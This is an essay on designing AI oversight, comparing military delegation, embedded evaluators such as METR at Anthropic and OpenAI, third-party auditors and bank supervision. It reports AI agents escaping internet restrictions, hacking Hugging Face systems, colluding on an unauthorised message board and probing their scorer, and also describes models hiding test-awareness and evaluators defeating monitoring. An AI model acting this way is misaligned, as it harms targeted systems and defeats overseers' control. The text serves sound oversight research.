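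American generals have made similar complaints. In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Stephen Townsend conceded that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere" because practice differed so much from what the doctrine promised. Senior leaders blamed mandatory training that had left junior officers little chance to lead. An article in the Army War College's War Room mentions student research that pointed to bureaucracy in barracks as another obstacle. Officers who need permission for small things in peacetime are unlikely to make large decisions confidently in war. A regulator that tells its inspectors they may use their judgment but makes them clear every request with headquarters should expect the same result.

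### The directed telescope

A commander who delegates still wants to know what is happening, but reports through the chain of command come from the people whose performance is in question. *The Directed Telescope* (Griffin, 1985) surveys the traditional remedy, a small group of trusted officers whom the commander sends outside the chain of command to look at something and report back in person. The term *directed telescope* comes from the historian Martin van Creveld.

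Napoleon used aides as observers to make up for the faults of written reports, which often lacked detail, left out morale and the quality of leadership, and sometimes flattered the units that wrote them. He ordered one aide to visit an army corps and describe its commander, infantry, artillery, stores and hospitals, and any rumours going around. Economists would later call much of this soft information.

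In the American Civil War, Robert E. Lee at first delegated without such a check. He gave his generals simple mission-type orders and saw no need to verify their reports. After the Seven Days' Battles of 1862, he recognised that he had no way of knowing what his division commanders were doing in combat. The following year he asked for a separate corps of trained staff officers to see that units carried out their orders.

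Better communications did not remove the need for observers on the spot. In the First World War, British headquarters came to depend on telephones and telegraphs. At the Somme in 1916, General Douglas Haig kept to his plan without knowing the conditions at the front, and the army suffered almost 60,000 casualties in one day. Griffin blames the lack of a directed telescope, though the attack had many other faults. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* argues that AI can now condense the mass of battlefield information while leaving commanders at the front their autonomy. That may be right, but the telephone also gave generals more information and made them feel better informed than they were.

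Bernard Montgomery, a young staff officer in that war, resolved never to be so ignorant. As a field marshal in the Second World War, he used liaison officers, usually no more than six to eight at a time, who drove to the front each day and answered close questioning when they returned. They had all seen combat, and most did not want a military career, which presumably made it easier to report bad news about a general. Winston Churchill watched them report and valued them as a check on what the various headquarters had sent.

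Commanders had good reason to dislike liaison officers, who sometimes issued orders to their seniors in the name of the commander who had sent them. Under Joseph Joffre, the French commander in the First World War, many commanders lost their posts because of adverse reports from young captains and majors. Griffin also records cases in which a commander lost a battle after taking an observer's word at face value. The German army seems to have handled this better. Its staff officers returned to the same stretch of front every week with a questionnaire on morale, supplies and fortifications. In time the local commanders stopped treating them as outsiders and spoke more openly. This familiarity improved the reports, but an AI regulator would see it as the start of regulatory capture.

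Griffin concludes that the benefits far outweighed the harm, but that conclusion deserves some caution. The US Army asked for the study because it wanted to develop a role for officers of this kind, and Griffin chose cases partly by what was in the Army staff college's library, where it is easy to find famous generals who won and used liaison officers. Still, it is believable that the worst results came from the two extremes, observers who merely carried messages and observers who could end a general's career.

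### Special operations in Iraq

The best-known recent case of delegation is the American special operations task force in Iraq under General Stanley McChrystal, who took command in 2003. In the Brookings Institution's *The Evolution of Joint Special Operations Command* (2013), McChrystal said that when he arrived, small teams were working from 14 or 15 places, each with a single intelligence specialist and a connection to headquarters too slow for images or long documents. The teams sent phones and papers captured in raids to Baghdad in sacks, which sat in piles for weeks, so even a map to the enemy leader's house could have gone unnoticed.

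The teams were already very good at raids, but raids were only part of a five-step cycle: finding a target, fixing its location, capturing or killing it, exploiting what the raid turned up, and analysing the results to find the next target. Different organisations handled different steps and lost time and information at each handover. McChrystal called these gaps "blinks". The soldiers carrying out a raid often knew little more than the address.

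The task force closed the gaps by giving people on the spot both more authority and more information. *The Irreducible Minimum* (Shultz, 2018) describes how it gave up its top-down style because waiting for senior leaders took too long. It also joined its raiding teams to analysts from the CIA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and other bodies. McChrystal's daily update began with about 50 leaders. By the time he left, more than 7,000 people were following it for 90 minutes every day, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2014). A review of McChrystal's book, *Team of Teams*, describes how the organisations involved also posted staff to one another, and how the task force opened its briefings to people who had no strict need to know.

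In the middle of an operation, a drone turned back because its pilot, thousands of miles away in the United States, did not want to risk it in bad weather. McChrystal would have let it crash. He thought the pilot was a good person who had been given the wrong priorities, so the task force placed liaison officers beside the drone crews and made sure the crews shared the credit when an operation succeeded. The pilot's aims differed from the task force's because of where he sat and whose instructions he had, both of which were fairly easy to change.

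According to McChrystal, the task force carried out 18 raids in August 2004 and 300 in August 2006, and it found its target in a larger share of the later raids. It had once needed about two weeks to get from one raid to the next target which that raid revealed, but by 2006 it could do this three times in a night.

Cooperation remained difficult. Some agencies sent their best people, while others sent people they wanted out of the office or told their representatives to share nothing. The task force also could not decide everything itself. In 2004 it wanted to raid a suspected weapons store in Fallujah but got permission only for an air strike, not a ground attack. McChrystal also set rules that no team could waive, including that anyone who abused a detainee would be court-martialed.

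These are a commander's figures about his own command. Shultz (2016), in *Military Innovation in War*, supports them in more detail, but draws on memoirs and interviews with the task force's leaders, so it is hardly an independent check. The number of raids also measures activity, not results. Violent incidents in Iraq rose from over 1,400 a week in September 2006 to almost 1,800 the next summer, while the task force was raiding at its full rate. They fell below 200 by the end of 2009, but by then the United States had sent 30,000 more troops and changed its strategy, and many Sunni tribes had turned against al-Qaeda. Shultz quotes research that found that, without the tribes, violence would still have been at mid-2006 levels when the extra troops left. Al-Qaeda in Iraq later recovered and became Islamic State.

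Circumstances also contributed to the task force's success. A reviewer in War on the Rocks pointed out that Iraq was the main American effort, with abundant resources and committed partners, and wished McChrystal had compared it with Afghanistan, where authority was more scattered and some partners' loyalty was in doubt. An article in Small Wars Journal likewise attributes much of the success to several fortunate developments coinciding. The case is good evidence that delegating decisions and sharing information widely can make an organisation much faster, but weak evidence that these practices led to military success. It also cannot show what delegation would have done without the sharing, because the task force introduced both together.

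### What applies to AI oversight

A government could give its inspectors instructions much like commander's intent. For an inspector posted to an AI company, they might read: "No model should act anywhere in this company where staff cannot see it and stop it. Find out whether the company meets this standard, and tell us within a day if it does not." The inspector would then choose whom to interview and which alarms to test. Headquarters could ask each inspector to reply with a plan, as Grant asked Sherman to do, and could occasionally send someone else to inspect the same company.

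AI oversight lacks other parts of the military model. No official can give orders to evaluators who are a company's guests. An army trains its officers in a common doctrine for years, while evaluators still have no agreed methods of measurement. In Iraq, thousands of people heard the same briefing every day. Inspectors at competing companies could not hold such a meeting unless the law let them share trade secrets, and without the meeting each would decide using information from only one company.

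Speed, which justified delegation in Iraq, is also only sometimes necessary in AI oversight. A central office could have taken an extra week over METR's findings on Anthropic without much harm, but a week is far too long if an AI agent switches off its own monitoring on a Saturday night. The Army's test of urgency seems right here, so the inspector should ask first when there is time and have some power to act when there is not.

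The company itself only partly fits the role of subordinate. California's law treats it somewhat like one by letting developers design their own risk management, much as a mission order lets an officer choose the method. But a general can count on subordinates to share the army's purpose, and has legal authority to command them and usually to replace them. An AI company answers to its investors and competes for customers. Its *b* may be large, nobody outside knows how large, and telling the company what the government intends will do little to reduce it. By Dessein's reasoning, this conflict of interest is as good a reason not to let the company judge whether its methods are adequate as its knowledge is to let it choose them.

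Unlike a soldier given an order, a company that faces a fine or a ban is generally entitled to know the case against it, to respond, and to appeal to someone who did not bring the case. An inspector on site cannot provide all of this, and probably should not judge a case they investigated. A law could still let inspectors order a short pause, of perhaps 72 hours, while officials with the power to decide heard both sides. Because this review is in effect a veto, Dessein's result suggests that inspectors who expect their superiors to reverse them may order only the pauses they are sure headquarters would have ordered anyway.

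## Evaluators and auditors inside AI companies

No evaluator inside an AI company can yet order even a short pause. Evaluators can look around, ask questions and usually publish what they find, on terms the company has accepted. Companies and evaluators have worked out those terms largely since March 2026, and the terms determine how much of what evaluators learn reaches people outside the company.

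### How an embedded assessment works

Most outside testing of frontier AI happens at a distance. In assessing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own remotely. A tester in that position can check some of the company's answers but has little chance of noticing what the company left out.

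In an *embedded assessment*, the evaluators usually work in the company's offices. Charnock, Williams and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describe in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) how one could run. Evaluators would draw on the company's systems, staff and documents, and use each to check the others. If a document states that a monitor covers every AI agent, they could ask an engineer how it does so and then try to get something past it. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar work, such as the company's risk assessors, and want the company to explain any refusal of a request.

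Evaluators would start with the company's use of AI in its own work. They would examine whether monitoring catches harmful behaviour by AI agents and whether anyone follows up the alarms. They would also test whether agents can get around limits on their access, and whether models behave as their developers intend, both during and after training. Training is especially hard to assess from outside. While OpenAI was training o3, the rate at which the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be under test rose from 2 percent to over 20 percent. A model can also learn to make its reasoning look innocent, so a bad tendency that showed halfway through training may leave no visible trace in the finished version.

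The evaluators write a report, which the company reads before publication. Charnock and colleagues propose letting the company remove sensitive material but not findings that are merely embarrassing. The evaluators would keep control of the text and state whether any removal affected their conclusions. For Mythos 5.1, by contrast, Anthropic could edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final version and disclosed the arrangement.

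### Benefits and costs

Charnock and colleagues claim five benefits for this approach:

- Evaluators can see sensitive material more securely on site, because the company does not have to expose it over the internet or trust someone else's network.
- They can assess risks that depend on the company's internal systems, which are hard to copy faithfully for an outsider.
- They can follow up surprises by asking another question or requesting another file.
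- They may find weaknesses before these cause harm.
- If something does go wrong, an investigation can start sooner, because the evaluators already have a contract and know the systems.

The early cases support the claims about internal systems and weaknesses fairly well, but the claim that resident evaluators would speed up investigations is still a prediction. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident appeared about six weeks after the last events it covered, and nobody knows how much time resident evaluators would have saved.

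The drawbacks fall mostly on the companies. Evaluators learn trade secrets, including some they never asked about. They may also find something that damages the company's reputation or leads to a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues mention the bank Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. As long as assessments are voluntary, only companies that agree to them run this risk, which puts the more cooperative ones at a disadvantage. Both sides also spend staff time, and this burden is probably heavier for the evaluators, because few organisations can do this work.

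Some of the proposed measures to protect company secrets would reduce the benefit of having evaluators on site. A company could escort evaluators and keep them physically apart from operations outside the assessment. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators might otherwise overhear conversations, and that employees may tell them informally about concerns they have not raised with management. The company sees this as a risk, but it is one of the main reasons for an overseer to have somebody in the building, since it is how an evaluator would hear that staff had started joking about the alerts.

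A more troubling option is a contract that lets the developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. Charnock and colleagues mention it as a way to reassure nervous companies. But if companies could stop assessments that were going badly, the public would see mainly the ones that went well, and even an honest favourable report would be weaker evidence.

### Seven things to settle in advance

Charnock and colleagues break the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions.

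| Question | Options | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| What may evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal AI agents; the agents' permissions and security controls; model alignment | All of these at a minimum, with other areas to follow |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All of these, with access equal to that of comparable employees |
| How long does it last? | A fixed period, a flexible period, or continuously | Continuously |
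| When does it happen? | When the developer chooses, periodically, after particular events, or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | All agreed beforehand |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
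| Where do serious concerns go? | No set route, a senior employee, the board or a similar body, or a government | A senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and later also a government |

The last row concerns *escalation*, which means passing a concern to someone with more authority under rules agreed beforehand. Under the recommended rules, a serious concern at first stays within the company's governance. At OpenAI it would end with the board's Safety and Security Committee, and at Anthropic with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. Charnock and colleagues would involve a government as the practice matures, and only where other mechanisms had failed.

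This makes sense for a fault that the company can fix overnight. It works much less well for a concern about the company's own decisions. Suppose an evaluator believes that managers are ignoring warnings to meet a launch date. The evaluator would raise the concern with a senior employee, who may have helped to set the date, and then with the board. Officials might read about it in the next quarterly report, up to three months later, unless the company treated the launch date as a secret.

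### The first assessments

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor its internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The evaluator found previously unknown weaknesses, including at least one that an outsider would probably have missed without detailed knowledge of how Anthropic's systems fit together. METR also found several new vulnerabilities in a similar pilot exercise at OpenAI, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

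The March pilot is good evidence that a skilled person with access can find such problems quickly. It cannot show how many remained, because one person looked at part of one company's monitoring for three weeks.

The second assessment followed an accident in the summer of 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing internally got round their restrictions on internet access and broke into systems at Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days, which the AI agents coordinated on an unauthorised shared message board. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, investigated it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises.

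Because they were there, the investigators could ask how OpenAI had put together the data they were reading, and they requested a fuller set when they saw that the transcripts were incomplete. They concluded that one of the models' main motives was to understand how the program that scored them worked. That motive matters for deciding what to fix, because a model that breaks out to learn about its scorer may do so again in a different test.

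According to Charnock and colleagues, though, the embedded investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The three investigators also had far more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In effect, they were like a small central office, judging events from records that OpenAI had selected and summaries that they could only partly check. Better models should make the summaries more reliable, but evaluators would still need a way to find the remaining errors.

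OpenAI redacted little from the published account, and nothing important to the conclusions apart from exceptions that METR marks in the text. Anthropic redacted far more in November, perhaps because of the subject. Records of agents misbehaving are embarrassing, but they probably help a competitor less than data on how a company speeds up its research. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, but if others are similar, companies will be more open about their agents' misbehavior than about the pace of their research.

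### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic moved from single projects to a continuing arrangement in October. Six METR employees now have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto what they publish but can require some redactions. Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Evaluators other than METR have less access and more limited rights to publish.

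OpenAI has four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI's agreements with them divide the work by giving each an agreed scope. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic has given one team a wide view, while OpenAI has given four organisations narrower ones. A wide view makes it easier to notice connections. For example, the METR team might hear from an engineer that a launch date is now earlier, and then find that staff are closing alerts faster. Under OpenAI's terms, each fact could reach a different assessor, or none at all. But with four assessors, it matters less if one becomes too friendly with the company. The delays are a weakness in OpenAI's terms, because a report held back for some months may describe models that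 the company has already replaced.

METR is also the only evaluator with access to both companies, so it is unusually well placed to notice when the same problem occurs at each. Its confidentiality agreements determine whether it may act on what it notices. An evaluator who learned of a fault at one company could look for it at the other without naming anyone, but might not be allowed to tell the second company the reason for the search.

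Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests make findings more useful to others because another evaluator can run the same test on a monitoring system and get the same answer. Readers have to take on trust the impressions an evaluator forms over six months of informal conversations with the staff who run the system, because nobody can repeat those conversations.

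### How much of METR's evidence got out

METR's study of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is the best test so far of whether knowledge held inside a company can be passed to outsiders. The work occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR saw data on several stages of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model but, as Lorica notes, did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or the unreleased models.

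*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. But according to Brinsa, most of the staff who worked on the assessment ended up thinking that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Mowshowitz did not find this surprising, since the companies had been making similar claims in public for some time. Those claims also serve as advertising, however, and METR could check them.

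Some of the most useful evidence, the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models, did get out. These scores make it much harder to argue that the company's progress has been steady apart from one jump with the first Mythos model, as someone looking only at released models could. With them included, METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's main capability index since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation and guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

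METR also published a comparison that no outsider could have made, between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but that it also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public version's "less than two". The numerical difference is tiny, but it matters because it affects what the public was told about whether Anthropic had crossed an early-warning threshold.

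METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. This may be the most important finding for a government deciding how soon it must act, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Officials therefore cannot tell which bottlenecks METR considered, or how close any of them came to changing its conclusion.

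The agreement let Anthropic redact anything not already public. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether the findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the information they covered. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

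The main problem here was probably confidentiality rather than soft information. Much of what METR saw consisted of numbers and forecasts, which would have reached a central office intact, but the company did not want them made public. Confidentiality is easier to deal with than soft information, because a company's reasons for hiding figures from competitors don't justify hiding them from officials who are bound to secrecy. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

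Even the full report would leave some questions open because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain how to combine it. An official with the full report would also need someone able to argue with METR about what the evidence means.

The published material shows why such an argument would be worthwhile. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate dropped when it included other developers' models, and that METR considered two explanations. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the recent improvement look too large, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. A central office with data from several companies might be able to tell which explanation is right.

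The finding changed again once it was public. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. It left out METR's restriction to well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Readers who knew the subject well also disagreed. METR officially called it only plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz, Cotra, who works at METR and described the study as the work of colleagues, read it as showing that the company had crossed the threshold. An official who had only a summary of the report could have reached either view.

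Because METR labelled the gaps, readers can more easily tell whether Anthropic removed a trade secret or bad news. Someone not employed by Anthropic had read the missing pages, could point out where they mattered, and still stood by the conclusion. The public now has to trust METR's word, rather than Anthropic's, about what Anthropic removed.

### Whether METR is independent enough

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, does not think METR deserves that trust. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) responds to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who proposed embedded evaluators in September and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges considers the comparison absurd and argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too weak to act as a check on it.

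Gyges bases the claim that METR is close to AI companies partly on METR's own disclosures. METR has stated that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre where some of those employees also have desks. Gyges believes that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. METR takes no cash from AI companies for its assessments but does accept free *tokens*, the units in which companies sell the use of their models, and Gyges argues that these are worth millions of dollars. METR's recent funding includes 10 million dollars from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation, funded the programme. Its main funders have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works there. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR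 but concedes that this is impossible to prove.

METR's record is the best evidence against the charge of leniency. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Among other things, it criticised Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey that had too few respondents and poorly framed questions. In November, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic, its host, about the early-warning threshold. Evaluators who were protecting Anthropic would have been very unlikely to publish either criticism.

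Still, neither disagreement had major consequences for Anthropic. A harder test would come if METR thought that Anthropic should hold back a profitable model. Until then, it is sensible to give METR's alarms more weight than its reassurances, as Sobel and Crawford's model suggests for any observer who may be too lenient. On that reading, METR's doubts about the threshold are more convincing than its agreement with Anthropic that the risk was low.

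This assumes that friendship with Anthropic would make METR lenient, but it could instead make the two think alike. People at both organisations tend to believe that AI is advancing quickly and dangerously, and a sceptic might suspect that METR found an acceleration because everyone its staff know expected one. The range of METR's estimates is wide enough to allow that suspicion, but if Mowshowitz is right that the result surprised METR's own team, they did not set out to find it.

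The tokens that AI companies give METR are a concern, but a smaller one than Gyges suggests. METR lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the companies that have given it access and tokens, so it does not depend on any one of them. But it uses the tokens for evaluations and research, and would find it hard to work without any help from the industry. That could make it reluctant to offend several companies at once.

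Gyges is right that METR, with about 35 employees, is far smaller than Anthropic, which has thousands. Six people cannot follow everything that happens at Anthropic, so they cannot certify that nothing is wrong. They can still find some problems, since one person found serious gaps in three weeks. Staff who know that an evaluator might examine any part of their work also have a reason to keep all of it in order.

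Gyges is also right that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Ending the arrangement would do some harm to Anthropic's reputation, since the public would notice if METR's reports stopped, and many people would assume the worst. That gives METR a little leverage over a company that wants to be seen as careful, though it would have none over a company that never invited evaluators in. So Gyges has a strong case against treating METR as a regulator, but a weaker one against using its findings. A government could use METR's reports even though METR cannot make Anthropic do anything.

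### Auditors and private verifiers

Auditors work to a set standard, so a central office can compare their results more easily than those of embedded evaluators. But auditors have less reason to pursue a problem that the standard does not mention.

The White House accord of September 2026 is the first large test of this approach for frontier AI. Its deadlines run from 31 December to 31 January 2027, so there are no results yet. Its wording seems to leave the companies some choice. Anthropic describes the pledge as one to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", and mentions it in the same announcement as METR's new access. If an embedded evaluator is enough to satisfy the accord, the six companies that promised to hire auditors could each do so differently, and a central office would have trouble comparing the results.

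From 2028, Illinois's frontier AI law will require large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks. Unlike the commitments in the accord, companies cannot drop this obligation when the findings are unpleasant. But each company writes its own framework, so an auditor may often be checking whether the company has kept promises it chose for itself. A company with a vague framework could pass more easily than one with specific commitments.

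Others would give private inspectors a larger role. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed a proposal for "regulatory markets" with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum acceptable level of some risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the outcomes. A related 2025 plan by the policy writer Dean Ball would make participation optional. Developers certified by an authorised private body would be protected from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI.

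These plans respond to the knowledge problem. A private regulator could pay salaries that a government cannot match and change its methods every few months, while officials would only have to judge the results. But lax oversight of frontier AI may do no visible harm for years, so a lax regulator could look exactly like a good one and appeal more to its clients because it is cheaper and less trouble.

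The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, objects to letting developers choose their own verifiers. Verifiers might compete to please the companies that hire them, and strict ones would then lose business. Under Ball's plan, a developer might also gain legal protection by choosing a lenient verifier, which would leave people harmed by the developer's models worse off than if nobody had inspected the company. Licensing helps only if the government can recognise leniency, which would require it to examine some companies itself or send a second verifier to check the first. A simpler remedy is for the government to assign verifiers and pay them from a common fund. Researchers have tested a similar arrangement on auditors in other industries.

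## Resident supervisors and paid auditors in other industries

A proper trial at factories in western India tested a plan in which the government assigns auditors and pays them from a common fund. In other industries, overseers work much closer to the companies. The largest American banks have supervisors who study one bank full time, nuclear plants have government inspectors with offices on site, and Boeing employs some of the people who certify its aircraft. These overseers learned a great deal from working so closely with the companies, but what they learned did not always reach someone who would act on it.

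### Auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit from an outside firm. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, although auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, which for most of them was less than the cost of taking all the measurements.

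Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment. It covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed this kind of audit. The researchers picked half the plants in each region at random for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned to it at random.
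- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- A technical agency made unannounced *back-checks*. Each reading had a 20 percent chance that the agency would return, usually within a couple of weeks, and measure the same pollutants in the same places.
- At the start of the second year, auditors learned that their pay would depend on how accurate their readings were, judged by the back-checks.

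The other plants kept the old system, and 29 percent of their audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because readings far below it would have drawn more attention from the regulator. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully on the plants that were not paying them, so the improvement came from the new incentives and not from better auditors.

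The new system also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under that system. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because Gujarat's regulator reserves its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. Under the old system, the regulator considered the audits too inaccurate to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Plants cut pollution once the reports were honest because they expected the regulator to read them and had reason to fear its penalties.

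This is unusually strong evidence, because random assignment rules out most other explanations. But the researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They have some weaker evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped by itself. A government that copied only the central fund could not count on the same results.

The method would also need changes to work for AI. Back-checks suit repeatable tests, such as whether a monitoring system catches a misbehaving agent, but not an evaluator's impressions of the staff. Because there are so few AI companies, a government would also have to check much more than the fifth of reports that were checked in Gujarat, though it could more easily afford to. At Gujarat's rate, an auditor who falsified ten readings had about an 89 percent chance of having at least one of them back-checked, but an evaluator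 who writes one report a year on one AI company would have an even chance of going three years without a check.

### Bank supervisors near and far

The Gujarat auditors spent about three days a year at a plant. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes much closer contact at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, one of the US central bank's twelve regional banks. In 2014, the bank assigned each of the largest firms it supervised a dedicated team of 8 to 21 people, plus an average of nine specialists in particular kinds of risk. The head of the team dealt with the firm's chief executive and board, while other members met the finance chief, the managers of each business and the internal auditors.

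These teams can request any report the bank produces, and they receive so many that they mostly look for what has changed. In open-ended meetings they ask questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" They often ask several people the same question, because inconsistent answers may indicate a problem. An evaluator at an AI company could similarly ask several people who reviews alerts.

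The teams had offices inside the banks for many years. They spent roughly 90 percent of their hours on site in the decade before 2014, but about 55 percent in 2014, when the New York Fed was moving them to its own building. By then they could use the banks' internal systems remotely, and the New York Fed wanted them to talk more to each other and to stay independent of the banks.

Eisenbach and colleagues describe this work without judging how well it succeeds. Other economists have tried to measure the value of having supervisors nearby by studying banks whose local supervisory office closed. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2017), in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, studied the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises nationally chartered banks from a headquarters in Washington and more than 60 field offices. They used old internal telephone directories to work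 out when offices opened and closed between 1984 and 2014, according to their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks’ Risk Taking?* (2017). They compared the banks that lost their office with other banks in the same metropolitan area.

The banks that lost their office let their ratio of core capital to total assets fall by 3.7 percent relative to the others. A bank with capital worth 8 percent of its assets would have ended up with about 7.7 percent, leaving it slightly less able to absorb losses. These banks chose to hold less capital, raising their dividends by 10 percent more than the others did. More of them also failed, mainly two to three years after the closure. The increase was small, at three to five extra failures a year for every 2,500 banks, and only marginally significant in the strictest comparison.

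Other checks make the local economy an unlikely explanation. When an office opened nearby, banks raised their capital ratios by a similar amount. State-chartered banks in the same places had different supervisors and showed no change when an office closed.

Headquarters could have seen the fall in capital, because banks report the figures every quarter. But local supervisors can require a bank to hold more than the legal minimum if they think its loans are riskier than they appear in its accounts. Gopalan and colleagues found that a closure had its effect through the ratings that supervisors give to banks. Officials in Washington apparently did not know the bank well enough to judge from the figures that its capital was too low.

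The evidence that distance itself caused the change is less convincing. The effect grew with distance among some groups of banks, but not clearly in the full sample. It was also about as large late in the period as early on, even though computers and email had spread in the meantime. This is a reason to doubt that remote access to a company's systems will replace a local presence, though the data end long before AI could read through a bank's records.

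Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage found similar results for small community banks in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*. They studied office closures by all three federal bank regulators between 2002 and 2013, comparing banks in the same county that answered to different offices. Banks whose regulatory office closed increased their lending by 6 to 10 percent, mostly in riskier kinds such as commercial property loans, and set aside less money for bad loans. A measure of their overall risk worsened by 19 to 32 percent of its average. Banks whose regulatory office had closed before the 2008 financial crisis were more likely to fail during it.

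Lim and colleagues found no sign that regulators closed offices because the banks there were already changing. Offices usually closed because a larger office nearby had too little work. After a closure, the banks also earned less for the risks they took. Lim and colleagues think small banks had benefited from the supervisors' advice, which is plausible, though supervisors would also have reason to favor this explanation.

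Closing an office may reduce the attention a bank gets as well as moving its supervisors farther away. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) looked at attention directly. Each of the twelve Federal Reserve districts concentrates on its own largest banks, and the size of those banks varies enormously between districts. In 2014, the largest banking company in the New York district had assets of $2.6 trillion, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A bank with $20 billion in assets is therefore a much higher priority for supervisors in St Louis than in New York.

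Supervisors' time records from 2006 to 2014 show that they spent more than twice as many hours on the top banks in each district as the banks' size, complexity and condition would predict. Hirtle and colleagues matched these banks with similar ones that ranked lower in other districts. The top banks' share of bad loans was 15 to 25 percent lower, and their earnings were steadier, especially in downturns. Their growth and profits were not lower. A 20 percent increase in supervisors' hours was associated with a 9 to 10 percent drop in earnings volatility.

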